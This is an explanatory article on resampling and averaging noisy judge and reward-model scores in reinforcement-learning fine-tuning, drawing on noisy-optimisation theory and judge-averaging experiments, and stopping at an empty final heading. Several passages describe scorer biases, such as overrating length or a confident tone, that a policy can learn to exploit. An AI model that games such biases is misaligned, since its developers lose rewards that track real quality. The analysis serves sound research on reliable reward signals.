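# Resampling and averaging of noisy reward signals in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

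## How a score trains a model, and where noise enters

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in building a language model. The model has already learned to continue text by training on a very large collection of documents and, usually, to follow instructions by imitating sample answers. In this stage it writes its own answers, a scorer gives each one a number, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers rely on this stage for things that are hard to teach by example alone, such as tone, careful refusals and long mathematical reasoning. The model being trained is called the policy, and one complete output to a prompt is a response (many papers write "rollout" or "completion").

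The scores are only partly right. A language model that marks the same essay twice may give it a 6 and then an 8, so the policy learns from a number that could easily have been different. Averaging several scores can reduce this noise, but each extra score takes computing time that could instead be used for more responses, more prompts or a longer training run. Researchers disagree about which use of computing time is best, and understanding why requires knowing how a score changes the model.

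### One training step

Much current work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In each step, the training program draws a batch of prompts, and the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt. The responses differ because the policy picks its words partly at random. The scorer gives every response a number, and the program converts these numbers into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each response did than its group. The optimiser then makes the responses with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable. The next step starts from the updated policy. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses, while *ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026), a paper on noisy scores, used groups of eight.

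The size and direction of the update come from an estimate called the policy gradient. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, derives it at length. In its plain form it is an average over the B responses in a batch:

update ∝ (1/B) Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here π(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the policy assigns to response yᵢ given prompt xᵢ, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that response more probable. The advantage Aᵢ multiplies this direction, so its sign determines whether the parameters move that way or the opposite way, and its size scales how far they move. Practical algorithms also limit how far one batch can shift the policy, and often penalize drift from the starting model, but the scores enter only through Aᵢ.

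Why not use the raw score as the multiplier? On average that would give the right gradient, but individual updates would swing wildly. Subtracting a baseline, a number that does not depend on the response in question, leaves the expected gradient unchanged and calms the swings. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the policy's size to predict the baseline. GRPO does without that network and uses the group's mean score, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

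Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

(The group mean does include the response's own score, but this only shrinks each difference by a constant factor.)

Suppose a scorer marks four responses 8, 8, 10 and 2 out of ten. The mean is 7, so the differences are +1, +1, +3 and −5, and their squares add up to 36. Dividing by the group size of four, as the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does, gives a variance of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. Some software divides by three instead, which makes every advantage about 13% smaller. Now suppose the scorer had happened to give response A a 6.

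| Response | Score | Advantage | Score if A gets a 6 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +0.33 | 6 | −0.17 |
| B | 8 | +0.33 | 8 | +0.51 |
| C | 10 | +1.00 | 10 | +1.18 |
| D | 2 | −1.67 | 2 | −1.52 |

The update now discourages response A instead of encouraging it. The advantages of B, C and D also change, although their scores did not, because the mean and standard deviation are computed over the whole group. A group of equally good responses should produce no update, but a noisy scorer gives them different scores, and dividing by the standard deviation scales those differences up to normal size.

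### Three kinds of scorer

A reward model is a trained network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Lambert describes the usual design as a language model with one extra layer on top, which converts the model's internal state at the last token (a word or fragment of a word) into the score. The same input gives essentially the same score every time.

A judge is a language model prompted to score or compare responses, often against a written rubric. It generates its verdict by sampling words, so two calls on the same input can disagree. An automatic checker is a program that, for example, compares an answer with a known solution or runs tests on code. Rerunning a checker normally gives the same result, but that result can be wrong if the answer key has a mistake or the policy reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

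One training run can use both programs and judges to score outputs. In *Thomson*, a technical report on a model that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and news work, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) used programs to check whether cited authorities exist and judges to mark reasoning, drafting and relevance. They say they used judges because much professional work has no complete definition of correctness that a program could apply.

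Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, labelled to show which is better, and training adjusts the model until it tends to score the preferred response higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the same pairs without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

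### Two sorts of error

It helps to write a score as a sum:

observed score = true quality + persistent error + call noise

True quality is the score the developer would want the response to get, such as the one a careful expert would give. Persistent error is whatever the scorer gets wrong about this response on every call. For example, it may overrate long answers or fail to notice that a court case is invented. Call noise is the random error drawn anew on each call. It averages to zero over many calls by definition, because any error that doesn't average out counts as persistent error.

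Now let the same judge score one response k times, independently, and take the mean. The persistent error is identical in every call, so the mean contains all of it. The call noise behaves differently. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of k noise terms has k times the variance of one; dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves 1/k of the original. Therefore

error variance of the mean = persistent variance + (call variance) / k

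How much this helps depends entirely on the mix. The table compares two invented judges whose errors on a single call are equally large.

| Calls per response (k) | Persistent variance 1, call variance 4 | Persistent variance 4, call variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 4.25 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 4.06 |

Averaging four calls removes 60% of the error variance in the middle column and 15% in the right-hand one. Going from four calls to sixteen removes little more in either column. Patel and colleagues had one model score the same responses repeatedly and confirmed that real judges vary from call to call, but we can't tell from this variation alone which column a judge resembles.

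*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) correctly describes the mean of several calls as an estimate of the judge's expected score. That expected score is true quality plus persistent error, so averaging more calls makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the persistent error. The formula also makes the simplifying assumption that the variance between calls is the same for all responses. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives each pair of prompt and response its own unknown mean and variance, which implies that some responses need more calls than others.

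Lambert mentions a common way to make a judge more consistent, which is to set its sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) to 0. The judge then gives its most probable verdict almost every time. This reduces the visible variation, but any remaining difference between that verdict and the truth becomes persistent error, which repeating the call will not reduce.

Chen and colleagues build a practical test on a similar decomposition. They treat a single judge score as the judge's expected score plus independent re-scoring noise. To measure the noise, they score each of several responses to a prompt many times under identical settings and pool the variance within each response. They then take the variance across a group of responses scored once each, as in their training, and subtract the noise variance. This leaves the variance between responses in the judge's expected scores.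 They found the ratio of this remainder to the noise variance "empirically predictive" of whether a reward would improve during training, and they used it to reject bad judge configurations with little compute.

A judge that reliably preferred long answers would pass this test easily, because its persistent error is in the numerator. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot replace agreement with human experts, which they keep as a separate requirement. A stricter signal-to-noise ratio divides the variance of true quality within a group by the variance of the whole scoring error, including the persistent part. This ratio is more useful for training but harder to measure, because it requires knowing the true quality.

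Some errors do no harm in GRPO. If a judge is two points too generous to every response in a group, the group mean rises by two points and the advantages stay exactly as they were. Only errors that differ between responses matter, and the most damaging thing they can do is to reverse the sign of an advantage. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives the chance of avoiding this when the error is random. For a response whose true quality lies one standard deviation from the mean of a group of G responses,

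chance of the correct sign = Φ( √SNR / √(1 − 1/G) )

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. In a group of four, a ratio of 1 gives the correct sign about 88% of the time and a ratio of one quarter gives it about 72% of the time. If the error were all call noise, averaging four calls would lift the second case to the first. The paper calls its figure optimistic, because most responses lie closer to the mean than one standard deviation and their signs flip more easily.

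Call noise is unrelated to what the response contains, so over many updates it pushes the policy in no consistent direction, which makes training erratic and slow. Persistent error can be related to something the policy is able to produce, such as length or a confident tone, and then every batch pushes the policy in the same direction. Errors that persist for one response but follow no pattern across responses will largely cancel in a big enough batch, even though rescoring any one response would not remove them.

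### What extra compute can buy

*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), a study of how to divide a training budget, calculates the total number of responses by multiplying prompts per update, responses per prompt, and the number of updates. This formula doesn't include scoring. Scoring each response k times adds k judge calls per response, and Patel and colleagues point out that judge calls often cost more than the responses themselves. Even if a judge call and a response each cost one unit, a response with one score costs two units and a response with four scores costs five, so a budget of 1,000 units covers 500 responses scored once or 200 scored four times.

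Apart from simply running more updates, a developer can sample any of these again:

- Another score of the same response. This redraws the call noise and nothing else.
- Another response to the same prompt. It arrives with its own quality, its own persistent error and its own call noise. It also makes the group mean steadier, and it may turn out to be a better answer than any the group had.
- Another prompt. This makes the update depend less on which tasks happened to land in the batch.
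- Another continuation of a partial response. The program keeps the opening fixed and lets the policy finish it several times; the average final score then estimates how promising the opening was. Lambert mentions this as a way to get training labels for models that score individual reasoning steps. Chen and colleagues also restart the policy from consequential points inside long research tasks, so as to train skills such as summarising separately.

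*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound on how misleading training performance can be. If every response takes the same compute, the bound strongly favours more prompts over more responses per prompt. In practice, a model has to read each new prompt before answering, but further responses to that prompt reuse the reading. When the paper accounts for this, the best number of responses per prompt grows as the 2/3 power of the ratio of reading compute to writing compute, so an eightfold increase in the ratio raises the optimum fourfold. The paper describes its simple version as conservative because it lumps together variation between prompts and variation between responses. A similar saving may be possible with judges. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* requests eight verdicts in a single call, which allows the provider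 to read a long response once for all eight.

There are four positions on how to use a limited scoring budget. The first is to score each response several times and average the results, because training on cleaner scores more often pushes each response in the right direction. The second is to score each response once and use the rest of the budget for more responses and prompts, on the grounds that a large batch cancels the noise. Patel and colleagues instead favor changing the rule that turns scores into advantages, so that a stray score does less damage without extra scoring calls. The fourth position is that the most harmful error is persistent and follows a pattern the policy can learn, so the budget should go toward a better scorer because neither repeated scores nor larger batches remove that error.

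## What noisy-optimisation theory says about evaluating a candidate twice

Researchers in optimisation faced this choice decades before anyone trained a language model on scores. They work on problems where the only way to judge a candidate solution, such as a timetable or a dye recipe, is a test whose result varies between runs. Many use evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidates, score each one, discard the worse ones and make new candidates by altering the better ones. In fine-tuning, a candidate corresponds to a response and an evaluation to a judge call.

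In *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments*, Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette (1988) studied how to divide effort between evaluating each candidate carefully and evaluating more candidates. They showed analytically that less accurate evaluations sometimes make the search more efficient, and supported this with a practical example, aligning digital images. *Dynamic Control of Genetic Algorithms in a Noisy Environment* writes the constraint as T = M × N, where T is the number of evaluations available in one generation, M the number of candidates and N the number of evaluations per candidate.

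Explicit averaging raises N, the number of times the program evaluates each candidate, and uses the mean score. Implicit averaging keeps N at or near one and raises M, the number of candidates. *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation* (Halim, Singh and Ray, 2026) illustrates the extremes with a budget of 1,024 evaluations per generation, taken from a 2023 study by Ahrari and colleagues. Pure implicit averaging evaluates 1,024 candidates once each. Pure explicit averaging evaluates only 4 candidates, 256 times each, which cuts the standard error of each score to a sixteenth of that of a single evaluation.

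The usual explanation for why single evaluations work is that a large population contains many similar candidates, whose lucky and unlucky scores cancel. Rattray and Shapiro (1998), in *Noisy fitness evaluation in genetic algorithms and the dynamics of learning*, analysed a case where the cancellation is exact in an infinite population. In Boltzmann selection, a candidate's chance of being a parent is proportional to e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly the algorithm favours high scores. Gaussian noise with standard deviation s multiplies every candidate's expected weight by the same factor, e^(β²s²/2), which leaves the proportions unchanged. Noise does affect selection in a finite population, but Rattray and Shapiro show that a larger population can make up for it when the problem is large and selection is weak.

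The argument holds only if the noise is equally large everywhere. If some candidates have noisier scores, their factor is larger and the algorithm favours them because of that noise. According to Halim and colleagues, earlier theory found implicit averaging superior on smooth bowl-shaped functions, but Ahrari and colleagues traced that advantage to a steep function, symmetry around the optimum and constant noise.

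### The chance of ranking two candidates wrongly

Most evolutionary algorithms use scores only to decide which candidates are better, so noise does its harm by reversing comparisons. Take two candidates whose true values differ by d, and let every evaluation add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. The mean of k evaluations has noise variance s²/k, so the difference between two such means has variance 2s²/k. The worse candidate comes out ahead when the observed difference, which averages d, falls below zero. The probability of this is

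chance of misranking = Φ( −d√k / (s√2) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution again. For a true gap of 1 and noise of 2:

| Evaluations of each candidate (k) | Chance of misranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 64 | 0.2% |

The number of evaluations per candidate, k, has to grow as (s/d)² to keep the chance of misranking constant, where d is the gap between the candidates and s is the noise. Keeping that chance at 8% takes 4(s/d)² evaluations of each candidate, which is 16 when the gap is half the noise, 64 when it is a quarter, and 1,600 when it is a twentieth.

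Noisy comparisons become harder as a search succeeds, because the candidates become more alike. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped function, halving every candidate's distance from the optimum divides the gaps in value by four. If the noise stays the same, the number of repeats per candidate, k, must rise sixteenfold to keep the comparisons equally reliable. A k that was more than sufficient early in a run can therefore be nearly useless by the end.

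### What a guarantee costs

*Analysis of runtime of optimization algorithms for noisy functions over discrete codomains* (Akimoto, Astete-Morales and Teytaud, 2015) derives how many times to repeat each evaluation so that an algorithm that works without noise also works with it. The analysis covers problems whose true values are separate steps, such as whole numbers, where an average close enough to the true value identifies it exactly. The method repeats every evaluation enough times that all the averages in a run are very likely to be this close, so that the algorithm behaves as it would without noise.

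*Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (Roostapour, Pourhassan and Neumann, 2018), a survey of running-time theory, gives the number of repeats needed under Gaussian noise as close to 32s² ln(2L/δ), where L is the number of evaluations the noise-free algorithm needs and δ is the acceptable chance that noise spoils the run. With s = 1, L = 1,000 and δ = 1%, every evaluation needs 391 repeats, and a run a thousand times longer needs 612. The number of repeats grows only with the logarithm of the run's length because the chance of a large error in a Gaussian average falls exponentially as the number of repeats rises.

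Without the Gaussian assumption, if we know only that the noise has mean zero and finite variance, the sufficient number of repeats per evaluation rises to about 16s²L/δ, or 1.6 million for the same short run. It rises because rare, enormous errors are now possible, and one of them can shift a whole average. Both numbers are sufficient for any algorithm on any problem of this kind, so they overstate what a particular algorithm needs, but the difference between them still shows how much the shape of the noise matters.

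Doerr and Sutton proposed using the median of the repeated evaluations instead of the mean. Suppose each evaluation has at least a three-in-four chance of being within a quarter of a point of the true value. The median of k evaluations can be further off only if at least half of them are, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such counts, shows that the probability of this is at most e^(−k/8). For the run of 1,000 evaluations above, 93 repeats are then enough, no matter how large the errors in the remaining quarter of the scores are. Noise with a standard deviation of one eighth always meets the three-in-four condition, and for such noise the finite-variance bound for the mean still requires about 25,000 repeats.

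When the noise is Gaussian, the median needs about 57% more evaluations than the mean for the same precision. When the noise is skewed, the median and the mean converge to different values. For example, if a judge returns 8 nine times in ten and 2 otherwise, its median score is 8 and its mean score is 7.4. Judges also usually score on a fixed scale, which limits how far one outlier can shift the mean, so the case for the median is weaker for judges than in the general theory.

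### OneMax, with noise

The standard test problem in this literature is OneMax, in which a candidate is a string of n zeros and ones and its value is the number of ones. A simple hill-climber flips one randomly chosen bit and keeps the change if the new string scores at least as well as the old one. *Optimal resampling for the noisy OneMax problem* (Liu, Fairbank and colleagues, 2016) adds Gaussian noise with variance 1 to every evaluation. The two strings being compared always differ by one point, so the climber misranks them 24% of the time if it evaluates each string once and 1.3% of the time if it averages ten evaluations of each.

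The analysis tracks i, the number of ones in a string of n bits. If p is the chance of a correct ranking, i rises with probability (n − i)p/n and falls with probability i(1 − p)/n at each step. These probabilities are equal when i/n = p. With single evaluations, p is about 0.76, so the climber drifts to about 76% ones and stays near that level, because by then most flips are harmful and it accepts about a quarter of the harmful ones. It reaches the string of all ones only through a lucky streak. In the long run it spends a fraction pⁿ of its time there, which is about 6% for 10 bits and less than one part in 10¹⁰⁰ for 1,000 bits.

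This explains the pattern that Liu and colleagues found. With 10 bits, a run of lucky steps soon reaches the optimum. Starting from all zeros, the climber needs on average 206 evaluations to get there without repeats, 239 with two evaluations per string and 612 with ten, so repeats don't help. With longer strings they do, and the best number of repeats rises with the string length, n. The number of evaluations per string needed to keep the chance of misranking at one in n gives a rough guide to how fast: 11 for 100 bits, 20 for 1,000 and 28 for 10,000.

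In their survey, Roostapour and colleagues describe a noise threshold from Gießen and Kötzing for the (1+1)-EA, a close relative of the hill-climber that can flip several bits at once. On noisy OneMax, its running time is polynomial in n if the noise variance is at most 1/(4 log n), but grows faster than any polynomial if the variance exceeds this threshold by a constant factor. Averaging 4 log n evaluations reduces a variance of 1 to exactly this threshold.

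Qian and colleagues had reported in 2014 that sampling did not help the (1+1)-EA on this problem. They used 10 bits, a noise variance of 100 and up to 100 evaluations per string. As Liu and colleagues point out, averaging even 100 evaluations only reduces the noise to the size of the smallest fitness gap between strings. By the misranking formula, this lowers the error rate for neighbouring strings from 47% to 24% but takes a hundred times as many evaluations. The finding is correct for its setting, but a 10-bit string has only 1,024 possible values, so a nearly random walk will find the best one before long.

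The way these studies measured success is also a problem, because they stopped counting evaluations when the algorithm first reached the optimum. Under noise, an algorithm can't tell that it has reached the optimum and may move away again. In *Evaluating Noisy Optimisation Algorithms*, Lucas, Liu and Pérez-Liébana (2017) gave both algorithms 500 evaluations on the 10-bit problem with variance 1. They compared the usual success count with a stricter one, which includes a run only if the string returned at the end is the optimum.

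| Algorithm | Best k and success rate, stopping at first touch | Best k and success rate, final string |
|---|---|---|
| Hill-climber | 1 (97.4%) | 7 (65.4%) |
| (1+1)-EA | 1 (85.6%) | 5 (39.0%) |

So the advice to evaluate once came from the stopping rule, even on the tiny problem that seemed to support it best. The balance argument also supports this conclusion. With seven evaluations per string, the hill-climber would spend 73% of its time at the optimum in the long run, compared with 6% with one evaluation. Developers deploy either the model from the end of a training run or a saved copy that they must choose using noisy scores, so the stricter count is the relevant one for fine-tuning.

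Lucas and colleagues also tried a problem where each evaluation was a single simulated win or loss. The best number of repeats was 14 to 16, but even then the algorithms returned the optimum only about 1% of the time. Repeating evaluations cannot make up for a budget that is far too small to detect the differences between candidates.

The best number of repeats depends on the search method as well as the noise. In *Bandit-Based Random Mutation Hill-Climbing*, Liu, Pérez-Liébana and Lucas (2016) gave the hill-climber a memory of how the score had changed after earlier flips of each bit, and used it to choose the next flip. On long strings the plain climber did best with ten evaluations per string, the largest number they report. The version with a memory did best with two, and in some cases it needed a tenth as many evaluations overall. The memory implicitly averages out noise by pooling information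 across many strings.

A larger population does not always overcome noise. Roostapour and colleagues describe work by Friedrich and colleagues on an algorithm that repeatedly adds one new string to a population and then drops the string with the lowest score. With a large enough population, the algorithm copes with noise spread evenly over a fixed range. But with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation grows faster than n, no population of polynomial size finds the optimum in polynomial time, because one very low draw is enough to make the algorithm drop its best string.

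### Noise that fades near the optimum

For problems with continuous variables, researchers often use evolution strategies, which sample candidates around a current best guess, rank them by score, and move the guess towards the top-ranked ones. Astete-Morales, Cauwet and Teytaud (2018), in *Analysis of Different Types of Regret in Continuous Noisy Optimization*, summarise results for noise that is the same everywhere. Under strong noise and without repeated evaluations of each candidate, the strategies stagnate at some distance from the optimum, and the three researchers conjecture that they then do no better than random search in the long run. If the number of repeats grows during the run, the strategies converge, but slowly. The shortfall in true value shrinks at best in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of evaluations, so cutting it to a tenth takes at least a hundred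 times as many evaluations.

Evaluating each candidate a fixed number of times can be enough if the noise fades fast enough as the search nears the minimum. Cauwet (2014), in *Noisy Optimization*, studied noise whose variance is proportional to v^z, where v is how far a candidate's true value lies above the minimum. At z = 0 the noise is constant. At z = 2 its standard deviation shrinks in proportion to v, as do the gaps between candidates, so the ratio of noise to gap (s/d) stays the same throughout the run. Above 2, the ratio falls towards zero. Cauwet proved that for z above 2, a strategy that converges exponentially fast without noise also does so with noise, with high probability, provided the fixed number of repeats is large enough. The chance of misranking then drops so quickly that its sum over an endless run stays small.

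In an experiment with z = 2.1, 15 variables and a budget of 500,000 evaluations, the median result of 50 runs was best with 12 repeats, while the mean was best with 20. The mean was still bad with 16 repeats because a few runs diverged. A developer who can do only one training run has reason to lean towards the higher, safer number of repeats.

Cauwet motivates fading noise with a policy that always succeeds at its optimum, so its outcome doesn't vary there. The noise in pass-or-fail scores does fade this way, but not fast enough for the theorem. A policy that fails a fraction v of the time has outcome variance v(1 − v), which shrinks roughly in proportion to v, so z is about 1. By the same reasoning as in the misranking formula, telling a 10% failure rate from a 5% one with an 8% chance of error takes about 110 trials of each policy. Telling 1% from 0.5% takes about 1,200.

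### Repeating only the close comparisons

All these schemes give every candidate the same number of evaluations, although most comparisons are easy. Suppose ten candidates have noise of 2 points per evaluation, two of them lead the rest by 4 points, and the leaders are half a point apart. Ranking the two leaders with an 8% chance of error takes 64 evaluations of each, and evaluating all ten candidates that many times takes 640. A race gives every candidate a few evaluations, drops those that are clearly behind, and continues with the rest. If three evaluations each are enough to drop the trailing eight, the race takes 152 evaluations in total.

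Halim and colleagues' confidence-based ranking uses the same idea. The program evaluates each candidate three times and compares every pair with Welch's t-test, which checks whether two means differ by more than noise would explain, without assuming the two are equally noisy. It ranks candidates by how many comparisons they clearly win. Then it re-evaluates only the leaders and the candidates statistically tied with them, and repeats the ranking until no ties remain or the tied candidates reach a cap on evaluations. The cap averages 30 at the start and is higher for candidates with more variable scores. If too many ties remain after a generation, the program raises the budget for the next one.

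They added this to CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy, and tested it on 100 problems made from ten functions, five patterns of noise and two noise levels. Every method had 100,000 evaluations per run. The table shows the number of problems on which the new method was significantly better, tied or worse, using versions without limits on the variables.

| Rival method's response to noise | New method better | Tied | Worse |
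|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the population | 58 | 15 | 27 |
| Take smaller steps | 82 | 9 | 9 |
| Evaluate all candidates more often | 81 | 9 | 10 |

The results depended on the type of noise. Under constant noise, the competing method, which enlarges its population, was significantly better on 13 of 20 problems and worse on 5. When the noise rose and fell in waves across the search space, the new method did better on 17 of 20. In a one-dimensional demonstration with such waves, the population-based method moved towards a noisy region and missed the minimum, much as the Boltzmann calculation predicts. These results support Ahrari and colleagues' view that implicit averaging depends on even noise. They also show that enlarging the population remains a strong option when noise is even.

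The new method's advantage over plain repetition was also uneven. Halim and colleagues compared it, in a genetic algorithm, with a fixed 30 evaluations per candidate. It was better on 42 problems, tied on 55 and worse on 3, and 33 of the 42 wins came from two of the five noise patterns. It did better on 71 problems when compared with a rule that gave noisier candidates more evaluations whether or not their rank was in doubt. Such a rule can waste evaluations on candidates that are obviously bad.

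Repeated evaluation helps most when the gap between two candidates is about the size of the noise. The expected loss from picking the wrong one is the gap times the chance of misranking. With noise of 2 and one evaluation each, that loss is 0.05 for a gap of 0.1, 0.48 for a gap of 2 and 0.02 for a gap of 8. Nearly equal candidates are easy to confuse, but picking the wrong one loses almost nothing, so a scheme that keeps resampling until it has broken every tie will waste evaluations. The same reasoning applies to adaptive schemes for judge calls.

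### Selecting by rank and adding up scores

Almost all the algorithms above rank candidates and then keep or discard them. A small error in a score may change nothing, or it may permanently remove the best candidate. A policy gradient adds up contributions from all the responses, so a small error in one score causes only a small error in the update, and independent errors tend to cancel. The misranking formula therefore does not directly measure how much noise harms a policy-gradient update.

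Ant colony optimisation is a closer relative of reinforcement-learning fine-tuning. It stores a probability for each component of a solution, samples candidates from these probabilities, and then makes the components of good candidates more probable. Roostapour and colleagues cite a result by Friedrich and colleagues for a version whose updates are proportional to the score. On functions like OneMax, its running time grows only linearly with the variance of Gaussian noise, whereas the (1+1)-EA can take superpolynomial time. This is encouraging for scoring each candidate once, although a language model is far more complicated than a table of independent probabilities.

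The formula applies unchanged wherever fine-tuning involves choosing between responses. A judge ranks candidates when it labels the better response in a preference pair, and so does a developer who samples several responses and trains only on the top-scoring one.

One diagnostic from evolution strategies would transfer easily to reinforcement-learning fine-tuning. The competing method in the table that evaluates all candidates more often sets the number of repeats by splitting the evaluations into two halves and computing an update from each. It adds repeats if the two updates point in different directions and can cut them if the directions are similar. A developer could likewise score a batch twice and compare the two gradients to measure how call noise affects the update.

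Halim and colleagues, like the OneMax studies, count only evaluations, as if generating a candidate took no compute. This assumption fits language models badly because generating a response also takes compute. Rescoring an existing response therefore takes less compute, relative to generating and scoring a new one, than the theory assumes.

The theory also assumes that the average of repeated evaluations converges on the true value. If each response has its own persistent error, independent of the others' and with standard deviation b, the chance of misranking becomes Φ( −d / √(2(b² + s²/k)) ). With a gap d of 1, call noise s of 2 and persistent error b of 1, the chance of misranking is 38% for one evaluation and 26% for sixteen, and no number of evaluations brings it below 24%.

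## The case for scoring each response several times

Scoring each response several times and averaging the scores makes noise less likely to flip the sign of the response's advantage. When the sign is wrong, the compute that went into the response does harm. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng and colleagues derive the probability that the sign is correct as Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G)), where G is the number of responses in the group. This formula shows how much averaging can help. The factor 1 − 1/G appears because a response's own error also enters the group mean, so subtracting the mean cancels a little of it.

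Suppose a judge scores a group of eight responses, and its error variance on one call is four times the variance in true quality, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.25. If all the error varies independently from call to call, averaging k calls per response multiplies the ratio by k.

| Calls per response | Signal-to-noise ratio | Correct sign, one standard deviation from the mean | Correct sign, average over all responses |
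|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 70% | 65% |
| 4 | 1 | 86% | 75% |
| 16 | 4 | 98% | 85% |

The last column covers responses at every distance from the mean. It assumes that quality and noise are both Gaussian, which makes the chance ½ + arcsin(√(SNR/(1 + SNR)))/π. Zheng and colleagues add that training becomes unstable at signal-to-noise ratios that would be sufficient by this formula, partly because real judges also have systematic biases. This could be a reason to aim for a higher ratio, but averaging raises the ratio only by reducing call noise.

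Noise also weakens updates that have the right sign, because it inflates the standard deviation of the observed scores, which GRPO divides by. In a large group, the expected advantage of a response is its noise-free advantage times the square root of the score's reliability. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality, or SNR/(1 + SNR). For the judge in the table, the expected advantage is 45% of its noise-free value with one call, 71% with four and 89% with sixteen. A higher learning rate would restore the size of the expected update but would also amplify the noise.

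### Keeping only the best-scored response

The case is strongest for rejection sampling, where the policy generates several responses to each prompt and the developer trains it to imitate only the highest-scoring one. That response tends to be better than average, but noise also tends to have raised its score. If signal and noise have equal variance, half of its lead over the average score comes from noise.

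The loss is easy to calculate when quality and noise are Gaussian. Let m be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.77 for 16 draws. The winner's score then lies m standard deviations of the observed scores above the mean. Its expected true quality is that lead times the reliability, which simplifies to

expected true quality of the winner = m × √reliability

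in standard deviations of true quality. With 16 responses and equal signal and noise variance, one score per response gives a winner 1.25 standard deviations above average. Averaging four scores raises the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the winner to 1.58. Perfect scores would give 1.77.

Adding prompts can make up for this in a policy gradient but not in rejection sampling, where it produces more training examples of the same average quality, 1.25.

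Sampling more responses per prompt would also help, so a fair comparison holds total compute fixed. Suppose generating a response and making a judge call each use one unit of compute, and the developer has 80 units per prompt. The table shows the winning response's expected true quality at three signal-to-noise ratios for a single judge call.

| Scores per response | Responses | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 4 |
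|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.97 | 1.53 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 20 | 1.22 | 1.62 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.25 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| 7 | 10 | 1.23 | 1.44 | 1.51 |

With the noisiest judge, scoring each response four times improves the winning response by almost 30% for the same total compute. The improvement is about 6% at a ratio of 1, and at a ratio of 4, scoring once and generating more responses works better. Repeated scoring would be more worthwhile for long responses that take little compute to judge, and less worthwhile with judges that need a lot of compute.

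### How much repeated calls improve a judge

These calculations assume Gaussian errors that averaging can shrink to zero. Tests of real judges show how much of the predicted gain remains in practice. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham tested a judge on 1,753 examples from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, each with a query and four responses, one of them correct. The judge gave every response a whole-number score from 1 to 10, and they counted an example as right only if the correct response scored higher than each of the other three.

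They tested two changes, separately and together. The first averaged eight verdicts, and the second added one sentence to the prompt on what matters for that type of query, such as valid reasoning in mathematics. They wrote these criteria before collecting any data.

| Judge and method | Accuracy | Cost relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one verdict | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, one verdict, added criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
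| GPT-5.4, eight verdicts | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, eight verdicts, added criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight verdicts | 79.2% | 1.2 |

Averaging adds 9.8 points on its own and 8.9 when the criterion is already in use. The criterion adds 3.0 points on its own and 2.1 when scores are already averaged. It makes sense to add the criterion first because it takes almost no extra compute. The criterion left the spread between repeated scores of the same response almost unchanged, which suggests that it works by widening the gap between the scores of good and bad responses, whereas averaging reduces the noise in the scores.

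The second verdict alone provides more than half of the gain from using eight. Two verdicts reach 77.3%, three reach 78.4% and four reach 79.4%. Eight verdicts cost only five times as much as one because the provider charges just once for reading the query and response. At the same prices, three verdicts would cost about 2.1 times as much as one.

The last row of the table may be the most useful to a developer. Eight verdicts from the small model beat one from the large model by 7.5 points but cost a fifth more. Lail and Markham's headline gain of 13.5 points is also a comparison across models, between eight verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5 with the criterion and one from Claude Sonnet 4.6 without it.

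Part of the improvement comes from breaking ties. Averaging eight verdicts from GPT-5.4 cut ties from 20.4% of examples to 4.5%, and every tie counted as an error. If all of these ties were between the correct response and one other, settling them by coin flip would give an accuracy of about 82% for one verdict and 84% for eight, reducing the gain from 9.8 points to about 2. The gain with coin flips is probably larger than that, because some ties will not have involved the correct response. In GRPO, tied responses get the same advantage, so finer scores are still useful there if the new differences reflect quality.

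Averaging helped even with the judge's temperature set to 0. A single verdict was right 72.5% of the time and the average of eight was right 77.1%, because the model's output still varied between identical calls. All these tests ran with the models' reasoning switched off. Lail and Markham note that reasoning before scoring may itself reduce variance, and so could replace some of the repeated calls.

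### Judges that write their own criteria

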